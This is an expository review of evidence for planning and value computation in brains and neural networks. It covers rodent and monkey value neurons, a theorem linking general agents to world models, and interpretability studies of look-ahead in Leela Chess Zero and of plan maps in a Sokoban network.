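| Searches with a transition model | Goes right | Goes right |
| Stores expected visits for each door | Goes right | Goes left |
| Stores action values | Goes left | Goes left |

Momennejad and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on people in 2017. Participants adjusted to changes in both rewards and transitions, but better to changes in rewards. People who relied only on stored action values would have adjusted to neither. The better adjustment to reward changes suggests that people combine some stored predictions with some fresh computation. But people may also search in both cases and find new transitions harder to learn than new rewards.

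*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A rule like "after a win in room A, go left" can then fail, because the left door may no longer be the usual way to A. But an agent could track which room gives more reward and which door usually leads to each room, and learn a habit for each of the four combinations. Ten doors can be matched to ten rooms in more than 3.6 million ways, too many for any agent to practise. So the test is most convincing when training covered only a small fraction of the possible changes.

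### Foraging agents that seem to plan

Behaviour can also look like planning where nobody has run such a test. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks with PPO to survive in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid. The agent sees only a 9 × 11 window of the grid and has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food runs out locally, and every arena is new. Trained agents first explored in widening loops and then returned to food patches by direct routes. They tended to go back to patches where they had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often.

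Linear probes on the network's state could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues count this as evidence of planning. But they had trained these agents to report their position. Without that objective, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. So agents trained without it could forage in small arenas even though the probes could not decode their future position.

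Even the successful probes may not have found a simulated route. An agent walking straight towards a patch has a fairly predictable future, so a probe that could read its position and destination would predict that future well. The chance baseline, which was the agent's average displacement, doesn't rule this out. The preference for safe, well-stocked patches could come from learned scores for remembered places, which would be action values. Evidence of search would have to include predictions about patches the agent considered and rejected.

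### Neurons that seem to carry values

Recordings might answer questions that behaviour leaves open, because they can show the scores directly. Neuroscientists look for three main kinds of neuron that track value. If an animal is in the agent's position at S, an action-value neuron for going left should track that action's value, 9, whichever door the animal takes. A chosen-value neuron should track the value of the door taken, which is 9 for left and 5.4 for right. An offer-value neuron tracks the value of one good, such as an amount of apple juice, whichever movement would obtain it.

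In monkeys choosing between juices, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) reported offer-value and chosen-value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, say that numerous studies have since confirmed that neurons there encode subjective value. Reports of action values come mostly from the striatum, including one in monkeys by Samejima and colleagues in 2005. *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning* also mentions a report in rats.

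Some neurons' responses depend on both value and choice. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes recordings from 125 neurons in two monkeys. One neuron fired more for more valuable objects, but only when the monkey was about to choose the object. A neuron like this can't help the animal compare options, since it responds to an option's value only once the animal has decided to choose that option.

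Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the evidence for action values in the striatum was unsound. Researchers usually estimate two action values for each trial by applying a Q-learning formula to the animal's past choices and rewards. They then call a neuron an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values.

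Firing rates and action values both drift slowly, and slowly drifting quantities often correlate by accident. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, and 42% of them passed the test for action-value neurons, the same share as among simulated neurons that did encode action values. The test also identified "action-value neurons" in recordings from animals that had never done the task, including 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. To correct for this, they checked whether a neuron correlates better with the values from its own session than with values from other sessions. In one set of recordings from rats, this reduced the share of action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance.

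The other problem is that a policy looks like a pair of action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with no values at all. A single number W gives the probability of choosing the first action:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−W))

The learner changes W to make the action it took more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Of the simulated neurons that encoded P, the test misclassified 38% as action-value neurons. P rises with the first estimated action value and falls with the second, so a neuron that encodes it correlates with both. In noisy data, often only one of these correlations is significant, and the test treats the other as zero. The same error can occur when probing an artificial policy network for action values.

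The drift problem can also affect probes. Successive positions in a chess game are similar, so a probe trained and tested on positions from the same games can seem more accurate than it is. Testing it on games it wasn't trained on avoids this.

Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) with a new analysis of recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. Most of their tests that allow for drift found action-value signals above chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison between sessions found fewer signals, but still more than chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. They think this comparison may be too strict for their data, because rewards followed similar schedules in every session.

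They also checked whether the apparent action-value signals could reflect other quantities, using the difference between the two action values as a stand-in for the policy and their sum as a stand-in for the state value. Among neurons that responded to an action value, 13% to 43%, depending on the area, also followed the difference, and 26% to 63% followed the sum. No more than 23% responded to an action value alone in any area. So the brain probably carries action-value signals, but mostly in neurons that also carry other signals.

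None of this separates stored from computed values. The researchers calculated their action values with a formula for stored values, but an animal that predicted the reward would arrive at much the same values in tasks where each action leads straight to a reward. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* supports stored values more directly, at least in some neurons. It reports recordings from 5,109 neurons in the striatum of eight mice. Stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some of the recorded neurons, as expected if dopamine is a teaching signal that gradually builds up stored values.

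### Two options in turn

Erin Rich and Jonathan Wallis came closer to observing a comparison as it happened. In a 2016 paper, they decoded the moment-to-moment state of the orbitofrontal cortex during individual choices. According to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Can We Nudge Our Brain Activity to Make Healthier Choices?*, the activity alternated between states associated with the values of the two options. The alternation predicted whether the subject would decide quickly or waver, and individual neurons changed their activity as the network evaluated each option.

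The monkeys did not need to predict anything to value these options, although the alternation looks like one evaluator assessing two candidates in turn. *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex* describes a closely related task in which monkeys had learned to associate each of eight pictures with one of four values. The reward was either juice or a longer bar on the screen, which the monkey could later exchange for juice. A trained monkey can know what such a picture is worth without imagining the reward. The alternation is good evidence that the brain considers options one after another. It does not show that the brain computes their values from predicted outcomes, or that the alternation causes the choice.

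### Values for learning and values for choosing

A value signal may also play no part in the current choice. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, used a two-step task for rats that separates values used for learning from values used for choosing. A rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One of two outcome ports then lights up, and the rat has to visit it. Each choice port leads to its own usual outcome port 80% of the time. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. The rat therefore learns about the outcome ports but chooses between the choice ports.

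In the model that best fitted the rats' behaviour, the value of a choice port c comes from a search one step deep:

Q(c) = Σ P(o|c) V(o)

where the sum runs over the outcome ports o. Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single neurons or small clusters from the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. The activity of 36% of them varied with the value of the outcome port the rat visited. Only 7% followed the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13% followed the value of the port the rat chose.

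They then used light to silence this region in nine other rats. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made later choices less consistent with planning, but silencing it between then and the next choice did not. After silencing at the outcome port, the rat still took account of the reward it had just received, but outcomes from the two trials before had less influence. In the model, the rat combines each new reward with V(o), a running summary of earlier outcomes. The model would therefore produce the same pattern if silencing removed V(o) from that update.

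The signal therefore resembles the critic in an actor-critic system, which helps the agent learn but doesn't choose its actions. Its timing also supports this comparison. While the rat is choosing, the value of an outcome port is a successor-state value. It becomes the value of the rat's present state when the rat reaches the port, which is about when the neurons encoded it most strongly.

Neurons that compared the outcome ports during the choice would be hard to identify in this task. With transitions of 80% and 20%, the difference between the two choice-port values is always 0.6 times the difference between the two outcome-port values, so a neuron whose activity tracks one also tracks the other. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task in which the transitions reverse, which makes it possible to distinguish predictions of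 the next state from predictions of reward. It concludes that the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, predicts future states and that model-based choice depends on this region.

Miller and colleagues also assume that their rats plan. They included several model-free strategies in their model, and none improved the fit. But Akam and colleagues thought that highly trained animals in a task like this, such as these rats, were the most likely to discover a habit that imitates planning.

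Other experiments support a role for orbitofrontal values in choice. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex while mice chose between juices, and the choices became erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that inhibiting the region disrupts both choices based on reward size and choices based on reward type. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments that causally link offer values in the region to choices.

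Miller and colleagues suggest that the tasks or the species may explain the disagreement, and that the region may help revise the policy whenever new information arrives. In their task, this revision would happen after the reward. In the juice tasks, it would happen when the animal sees the offers, so silencing the region then would disrupt the choice itself. Either way, the same region can matter for choice in one task and only for learning in another, and researchers had to intervene at particular moments to find out which.

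### A transition model without a search

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a transition model, regardless of its training or design. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can have several parts that the agent must complete in order, such as reaching room A, returning to S and then reaching room B, and its depth n is the number of parts. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must be finite, fully visible and unchanging, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

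Under these conditions, someone who sees only which actions the agent takes for which goals can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimates come from giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose the left door leads to A 80% of the time and the agent can return to S after each trip. The agent must go left ten times and can aim for either at least eight arrivals in A or seven or fewer. Each aim requires a different first move, which reveals the agent's choice. The chance of at least eight arrivals is 0.68, so a perfect agent aims for that. If the options are at least nine arrivals and eight or fewer, it aims for eight or fewer, because the chance of at least nine is only 0.38. This switch in preference implies a probability near 0.8.

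For this door and a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 33, the formula gives an error of at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as it could (δ = 0.75), the limit rises to 0.2, but raising the depth to 129 lowers it to 0.1 again. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the limit at depth 33 is about 0.025 even for a perfect agent. That is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's estimates of rare events may be poor.

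Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy. To reach room A in one move, the agent only has to know which door is more likely to lead there, not the exact probabilities.

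A skilled, general agent can satisfy the theorem without searching. It could look up its moves in an enormous table of precomputed best moves, with one entry for every combination of state and goal. This agent would meet the theorem's conditions perfectly, and the method would recover an accurate transition model from its choices. But the agent would never predict a state. The information about transitions is spread across the table, and each lookup uses only one entry. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

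A real network could not store such a table for a large environment, so it has to compute its moves in a more compact way. It might do this by searching with a transition model, and the theorem makes such search more plausible for agents that handle many long goals. But a network could instead use its model only to predict the result of an action it has already chosen. The theorem does not apply to a network that plays only to win at chess, because that network has a single goal.

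## Does a chess network score the positions its moves lead to?

The network behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead in at least some difficult positions, but the experiments on it do not show that it chooses moves by scoring the positions they lead to. It evaluates such positions well when given them as input, yet researchers have found thousands of puzzles in which it chooses a move that goes against those evaluations.

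### A network made of squares

Leela is convenient to study because its activations correspond to squares on the board. The version most researchers use is a 15-layer transformer that gives each of the 64 squares its own vector of 768 numbers. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. Researchers can therefore ask what the network stores for the square h4 (column h, row 4), and whether any of that information reaches g6.

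The policy head scores each move by matching the square a piece leaves with the square it moves to, as in the network of Monroe and colleagues. The score for moving a rook from d4 to h4 therefore depends only on the final vectors of those two squares. Anything the network computes about the consequences of the move must reach one of those vectors to affect the score.

The value head combines all 64 vectors into probabilities of winning, drawing and losing, which give a state value, V(s), for the position on the board. A program has to enter the next position as a new input to get that position's value, V(s'), from the value head.

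Leela's full engine compares successor-state values. For each move, its tree search averages the value head's estimates for the positions it explores after that move. The studies of Leela's internals examine a single forward pass, without this search, to see whether the network does anything similar by itself.

### Future moves stored on their own squares

The first evidence came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They count each player's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third. In one of their puzzles, the player gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the sacrifice because of the checkmate, it should represent the rook's move somewhere, and they guessed it would do so on h4.

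They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They kept about 22,500 in which Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. Simple rules of thumb tend to fail in these positions.

For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for example by adding a pawn. They chose alterations that spoiled the winning move according to Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the weak network's output. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced one square's vector in one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. If the probability p of the right move fell, the original vector had contained information the network relied on. They measured the fall in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

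Overwriting the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most sensitive unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, L12H12, often copies this information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first, where the policy head can use it. Blocking the head's connection between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking its other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

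Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. When the third move was a rook move to h4, for example, Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving h4 through the "rook heads", which should stop the network from working out what a rook on h4 would attack. Across all piece types, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

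Finally, they trained a probe that takes the destination of the first move and predicts the destination of the third. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

These experiments establish look-ahead more firmly than a probe alone could, because damaging the representation of the checkmate makes the sacrifice less likely. But they follow only the line of play that Leela chooses, and Jenner and colleagues state that they did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Their puzzles would have made this difficult to test, because Leela gives the right move a high probability in them, which leaves no serious rival. Leela might examine only one promising line and play it unless it finds a flaw.

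A network can store a future move without predicting the position it leads to or scoring that position. The piece-movement heads suggest that the network computes some consequences of the third move, which is closer to predicting an outcome, but nobody has decoded a value from that prediction.

Leela's value head depends on the look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues got similar results throughout when they measured the predicted chance of winning instead of the probability of the right move. Leela's estimate of V(s) therefore comes partly from representations of future moves, and not only from a stored judgment about the arrangement of the pieces. It is still a value for the present position.

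The mechanism may also be specialised. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, most of the effects were weaker, and the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined.

### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Overwriting the destination square of the fifth move lowered the odds of the right first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, since overwriting its destination square had a small effect and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Probes could also find the destinations of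 the opponent's replies, but overwriting those squares had no clear effect of its own.

L12H12 seems to respond to a pattern of squares rather than a fixed number of moves ahead. It is most active when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else, whether at the start of the line or two moves later. A network that reuses one operation at several depths is doing more than recognising memorised positions. But the network relies on different heads for lines that end in checkmate and those that don't, and Cruz accepts that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

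The most useful experiment on search uses positions with two good candidate moves. Cruz filtered about four million puzzles down to 609 in which Leela gave at least 30% to each of two first moves and clearly predicted what would follow each one, giving two lines, A and B. Overwriting the destination of B's first move made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Overwriting the destination of B's third move often made A's first move more likely too.

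So Leela can represent a continuation for each of two candidate moves, and both continuations affect its choice. This is the best evidence so far that it has the first two parts of a generate-and-evaluate search, which are candidate moves and at least partial information about their predicted outcomes.

The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines by a common standard. The softmax makes A more likely when B's score falls, even if A's score does not change, so the result also fits a network in which each line affects only its own score. In a further experiment, L12H12 carried information back along each line separately.

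The sample is also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz plots. In at least half of the puzzles, the network already noticeably favoured one of the two moves.

### Do different moves rely on different features?

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied BT4, a larger and newer Leela network. The researchers trained sparse approximations of every attention and feed-forward step, which break the network's computation into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that is usually off and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "there is an enemy knight on this square". Each approximation has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square.

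To find the features behind a move m, they removed active features one at a time and recorded the change in the move's probability, P(m). They kept the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, and measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For two sets of 100, an overlap of 7.05% means about 13 shared features, which is more than the percentage may suggest. The last column of the table lists the number of shared features for each result.

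| Positions | Mean overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Network confident | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Top two moves close | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Random features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Lin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. They also report that features influence later features in their own set much more than those in the other set. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features in its own set by 67.1% on average and those in the other set by 1.8%.

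A network that only reacts could produce much of this pattern, because the policy head reads only two squares for each move. Lin and colleagues found that a move's influential features gather on its start and destination squares through the layers, until nearly all the influence is there, and they note that their findings fit this design. Two moves that use different squares must then depend on different activations in the last layers, however the network arrived at them. The overlap also nearly doubles when the moves share a starting square, as one would expect if the policy head's design causes much of the separation.

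Selecting features separately for each move further reduces the overlap between the sets. Because P(m) comes after the softmax, a feature that raises every move's score equally changes no probability and cannot enter any set. Suppose that two moves share all the probability, and that each set contains only features that support its move, meaning that removing the feature makes the move less likely. Removing such a feature makes the other move more likely by the same amount, so the sets cannot overlap, whatever the network is doing. Including features that oppose a move would increase the overlap, so the low figures suggest that the sets contain mostly supporting features.

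Noise may also affect the figure for confident positions. In these positions the favourite leads by at least 80 percentage points, so the runner-up has a probability of at most 10%. The set of features that slightly alter such a small probability may be partly noise, and noisy sets overlap less.

A search with a single evaluator could also show low overlap. A transformer uses the same weights on every square, so one evaluator could appear as the same feature active on the destination squares of both moves. Lin and colleagues label active features by their square, so they presumably count the same feature on two squares as two features. The overlap therefore does not distinguish moves that share an evaluator from moves that trigger unrelated learned responses. A count that ignored squares and used scores from before the softmax would be more informative.

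Some of the features do track value. One in the last layer is active on every square when the network's own value for the position is above 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and another when it is below −0.8. About 90% of the first feature's activations and 83% of the second's fit these descriptions. Such features are unsurprising just before the value head. They describe the current position, and because they are active on every square, they do not rank the moves.

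One position in the paper is evidence that BT4 does not compare the positions that all its possible moves lead to. White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. If the network had reliably scored the position after each move, it would have found the checkmate with the pawn still on the board. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

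Lin and colleagues also found a feature that marks squares an enemy rook defends. Copying its activity onto h7 lowered the probability of the queen capturing there from 28.8% to 9.3%. The capture would be a blunder if the rook defended h7. But the drop doesn't show that the edit changed a predicted outcome, because whether the rook defends h7 is a fact about the present board that a reactive policy would also need.

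### Solutions that disappear

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tracks the network's move preferences from layer to layer. The method skips everything after a chosen layer except rescaling, then applies the policy head to the result. The resulting player has an Elo rating of 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 with the complete network. The last layers therefore greatly improve its play overall, though there are exceptions.

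The exceptions are "forgotten puzzles", the paper's term for those in which the network ranks the right move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues left 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The selection also required that, once the first correct move had been played, the network gave each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50%.

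Look-ahead still operates in these puzzles. Patching the destination of the third move has a similar effect, and a probe can find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The probe finds the continuation of a move the network rejected, which one would expect a network that compares outcomes to represent. But the rejected move was the favourite in an earlier layer, so its continuation might be left over from that stage and not used in any comparison.

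The paper gives the network two positions as new inputs, one after the correct move and one after the move the network chose. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move.

In one of these puzzles, the right move is a rook sacrifice. The network gives it a probability of 88% after layer 10 but 12% in the output, where a safer rook check has the highest probability, 40%. When the resulting positions are entered into the network, its value head gives the player a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice and 0.8% after the check.

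The two heads do not contradict each other on the same input, though. The policy head has to choose from the original position in a single pass, whereas the value head gets a position one move closer to the win and another full pass to process it. When both receive the original position, neither recognises the win:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
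| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also checks whether the value of a position agrees with the average value of its successors, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For the forgotten puzzles, this average gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to positions with a winning chance of about 76%.

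As with stored action values, this agreement does not mean that the network predicts successors. The agreement also holds only on average. In the rook sacrifice puzzle, the correct move alone contributes about 12 percentage points (0.12 × 97.9%), but the value head gives the original position a 4.5% chance of winning.

These results are evidence against a full one-move search inside the network. If the network evaluated every successor position as well as its value head does when given that position as input, and chose its move by those values, it would have rejected the wrong move in 97.0% of these puzzles. Its estimate for the original position should also have been close to the 75.6% it gives after the correct move.

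That 97.0% overstates the value head's general advantage over the policy head, because the paper used only puzzles where the policy head had failed and where the network plays the rest of the solution confidently. The comparisons by Monroe and colleagues and by Ruoss and colleagues showed a smaller advantage in ordinary play.

### Is the training target to blame?

Leela's policy head was trained to predict how often a search visits each move, so it might give these moves low probability because the search rarely visited them. To check this, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* ran the search from the training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the right answer. In 77.5% of them, the policy was closer to the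 search's distribution of visits before the last layer than after it, so the last layer usually made the policy worse by the standard used in training.

The paper attributes the failures to a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% require a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Safe play is presumably good in most games, but the network also chooses it in positions where it is wrong.

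To test this explanation, the paper used a formula from an old version of Stockfish that measures the threats a player faces. It found the direction in the activations that makes the network favour moves that reduce those threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, just before the last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

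This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but the push may have done more than uncover solutions that the network had already found. Aggressive moves often solve puzzles, so making any player more aggressive should help. In the general set, the push also led the network to solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The rate for forgotten puzzles in that set was 62.4%, so having found the solution earlier does seem to matter, though the difference may be partly because the correct move was already ranked higher.

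In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step and loses first place only in the final feed-forward step. That step processes each square separately, so it cannot combine information from the squares of two competing moves. If a comparison of outcomes caused the change, earlier layers must have made the comparison and stored the result on those squares. A general bias against risky moves is a simpler explanation.

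The search outside the network corrects many of these errors. A low probability from the policy head delays the first visits to the right move, but once the search has tried it, the value head's high estimate raises the move's average value, and the search visits it more. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* finds that the full engine solves forgotten puzzles if it can search for long enough, and that it needs less search when it uses a policy read out just before the last layer.

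The network might still apply a cruder evaluator to its candidate moves within a single pass. Cruz's two-candidate puzzles would be a good place to look for one. A researcher could apply the same value probe to both continuations, then edit one continuation and check whether only that move's score changes.

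## What do the plan maps in a Sokoban network score?

The learned plan that researchers have traced in most detail is in a network that plays Sokoban. The network keeps its plans on maps that hold a number for each square and direction, and the largest number at a square determines which way a box will go from there. These numbers resemble action values, but they mostly measure how well a route is connecting a box to a target, not the reward it would bring.

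### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a small warehouse and can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so a single move can make a level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 floor. Finishing a level earns a reward of 10, and putting a box on a target earns 1. Pushing a box off a target carries a penalty of 1, and every step carries a small penalty, which was 0.1 for the networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained.

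Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to find out whether planning could emerge without a built-in planner. The version examined in later studies has three convolutional layers, runs through them three times before every move, and carries its activity over from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the level with one number per square. A final block of ordinary layers turns the maps into action probabilities and a state value.

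The network trained with a model-free actor-critic method and, after a billion steps, solved 99% of levels it had not seen. Networks with built-in planning did much worse. A value iteration network solved 56%, and ATreeC, an actor-critic relative of TreeQN, solved 57%. The value iteration network may have suited the puzzle badly, since it keeps one value per cell and a Sokoban state includes the positions of all the boxes. A large image network without recurrence solved 96%, so a high solve rate is weak evidence of how a network solves the levels.

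### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the network's behaviour, partly by testing whether it could use extra time. They made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the computation continued on the same picture. The networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a recurrent network without maps did not improve.

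Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the agent often gains this time without being forced to wait. Early in a level, it may walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about 75% of the circles that otherwise occurred in the first five steps. They also retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty. The agent then replaced many of its circles with waiting, while the total steps spent on the two stayed roughly the same. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network extra time to compute.

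This computation helps the agent avoid early mistakes. The network solves some levels only when it is given six waiting steps. Without those steps, it puts the first box in these levels on a target about four steps too soon, which can block the remaining boxes.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about these results, called the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimizer. A reader asked whether the network used the extra time to search internally, as the term requires, or only to extract more complex features from the current position, as a deeper network would.

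The objection is good, because almost any computation on a map benefits from more time. Each convolution in this network moves information by only one square, so information about a distant wall takes several rounds to reach a box. A value iteration network also needs more rounds on larger maps, even though it never lists candidate plans.

One result from 2024 fits such a spreading process better than a conventional search. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the number of waiting steps each level needed with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising partial solution first. Levels in which A* examined more positions did not need more waiting steps, but levels with longer solutions tended to. Spreading information along longer routes should take more steps. A different kind of search might also show this pattern, though, because the number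 of positions A* examines depends on its heuristic.

### Reading a plan square by square

Extra time is more informative if one can see what changes inside the network during it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and used linear probes to read its plans. For each square, one probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it, and another predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter it. Each probe can also predict that the event will never happen.

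To make a prediction about a square, a probe uses only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for it. This probe did far better than one that used the picture of the level, and adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores the plan for each square at that square, much as Leela stores a future chess move at the move's destination square. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

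Bush and colleagues then made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. The probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over those runs. In some levels, the predicted route grew outwards from a box and backwards from a target. In others, the network first planned a short route through an obstacle and then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The researchers interpret such revisions as the network evaluating its plans, but these are selected examples, and a network can revise a plan without scoring each one.

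To test whether the maps affect behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction the agent would need to move. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random vectors of about the same size.

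| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Box goes the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The maps influence what the agent does. But the levels were simple, and each set of 200 contained only 25 distinct designs, along with their rotations and reflections. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the more precise edit, which sets a probe's reading to a chosen target, on standard levels from the hardest set. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases, while changing the agent's planned direction worked in only 7.1%.

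Many of the failed box edits would have pushed the box into a position it could not be recovered from. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of box movements, with the agent's steps following from them. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

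These edits change the plan directly, rather than making a predicted outcome look better or worse and checking whether its score changes accordingly. They can therefore show that the network has a plan, but not how it chose that plan.

Bush and colleagues also saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The versions with more readable plans gained more from extra time. This fits the idea that the network uses the time to plan, but it is weak evidence by itself, because much else about a network also improves during training.

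In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the study's findings. They gave a group of agents the trained network and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the results and web access. The agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 main findings on average. They were best at finding representations of future moves and did not discover that paths grow from both ends. Chung worked on both studies, and the agents' training data may have included the original paper. But other AI systems given the same task recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, so remembering the paper is unlikely to explain the whole result.

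### How the network builds a route

Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the plan through the network's weights in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

Path channels are the maps that hold plans. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. Each direction has several channels, some for roughly the next 10 steps and others for 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels are useful when boxes have to cross the same square twice in different directions, because the network can store the later push in them until the earlier one is over.

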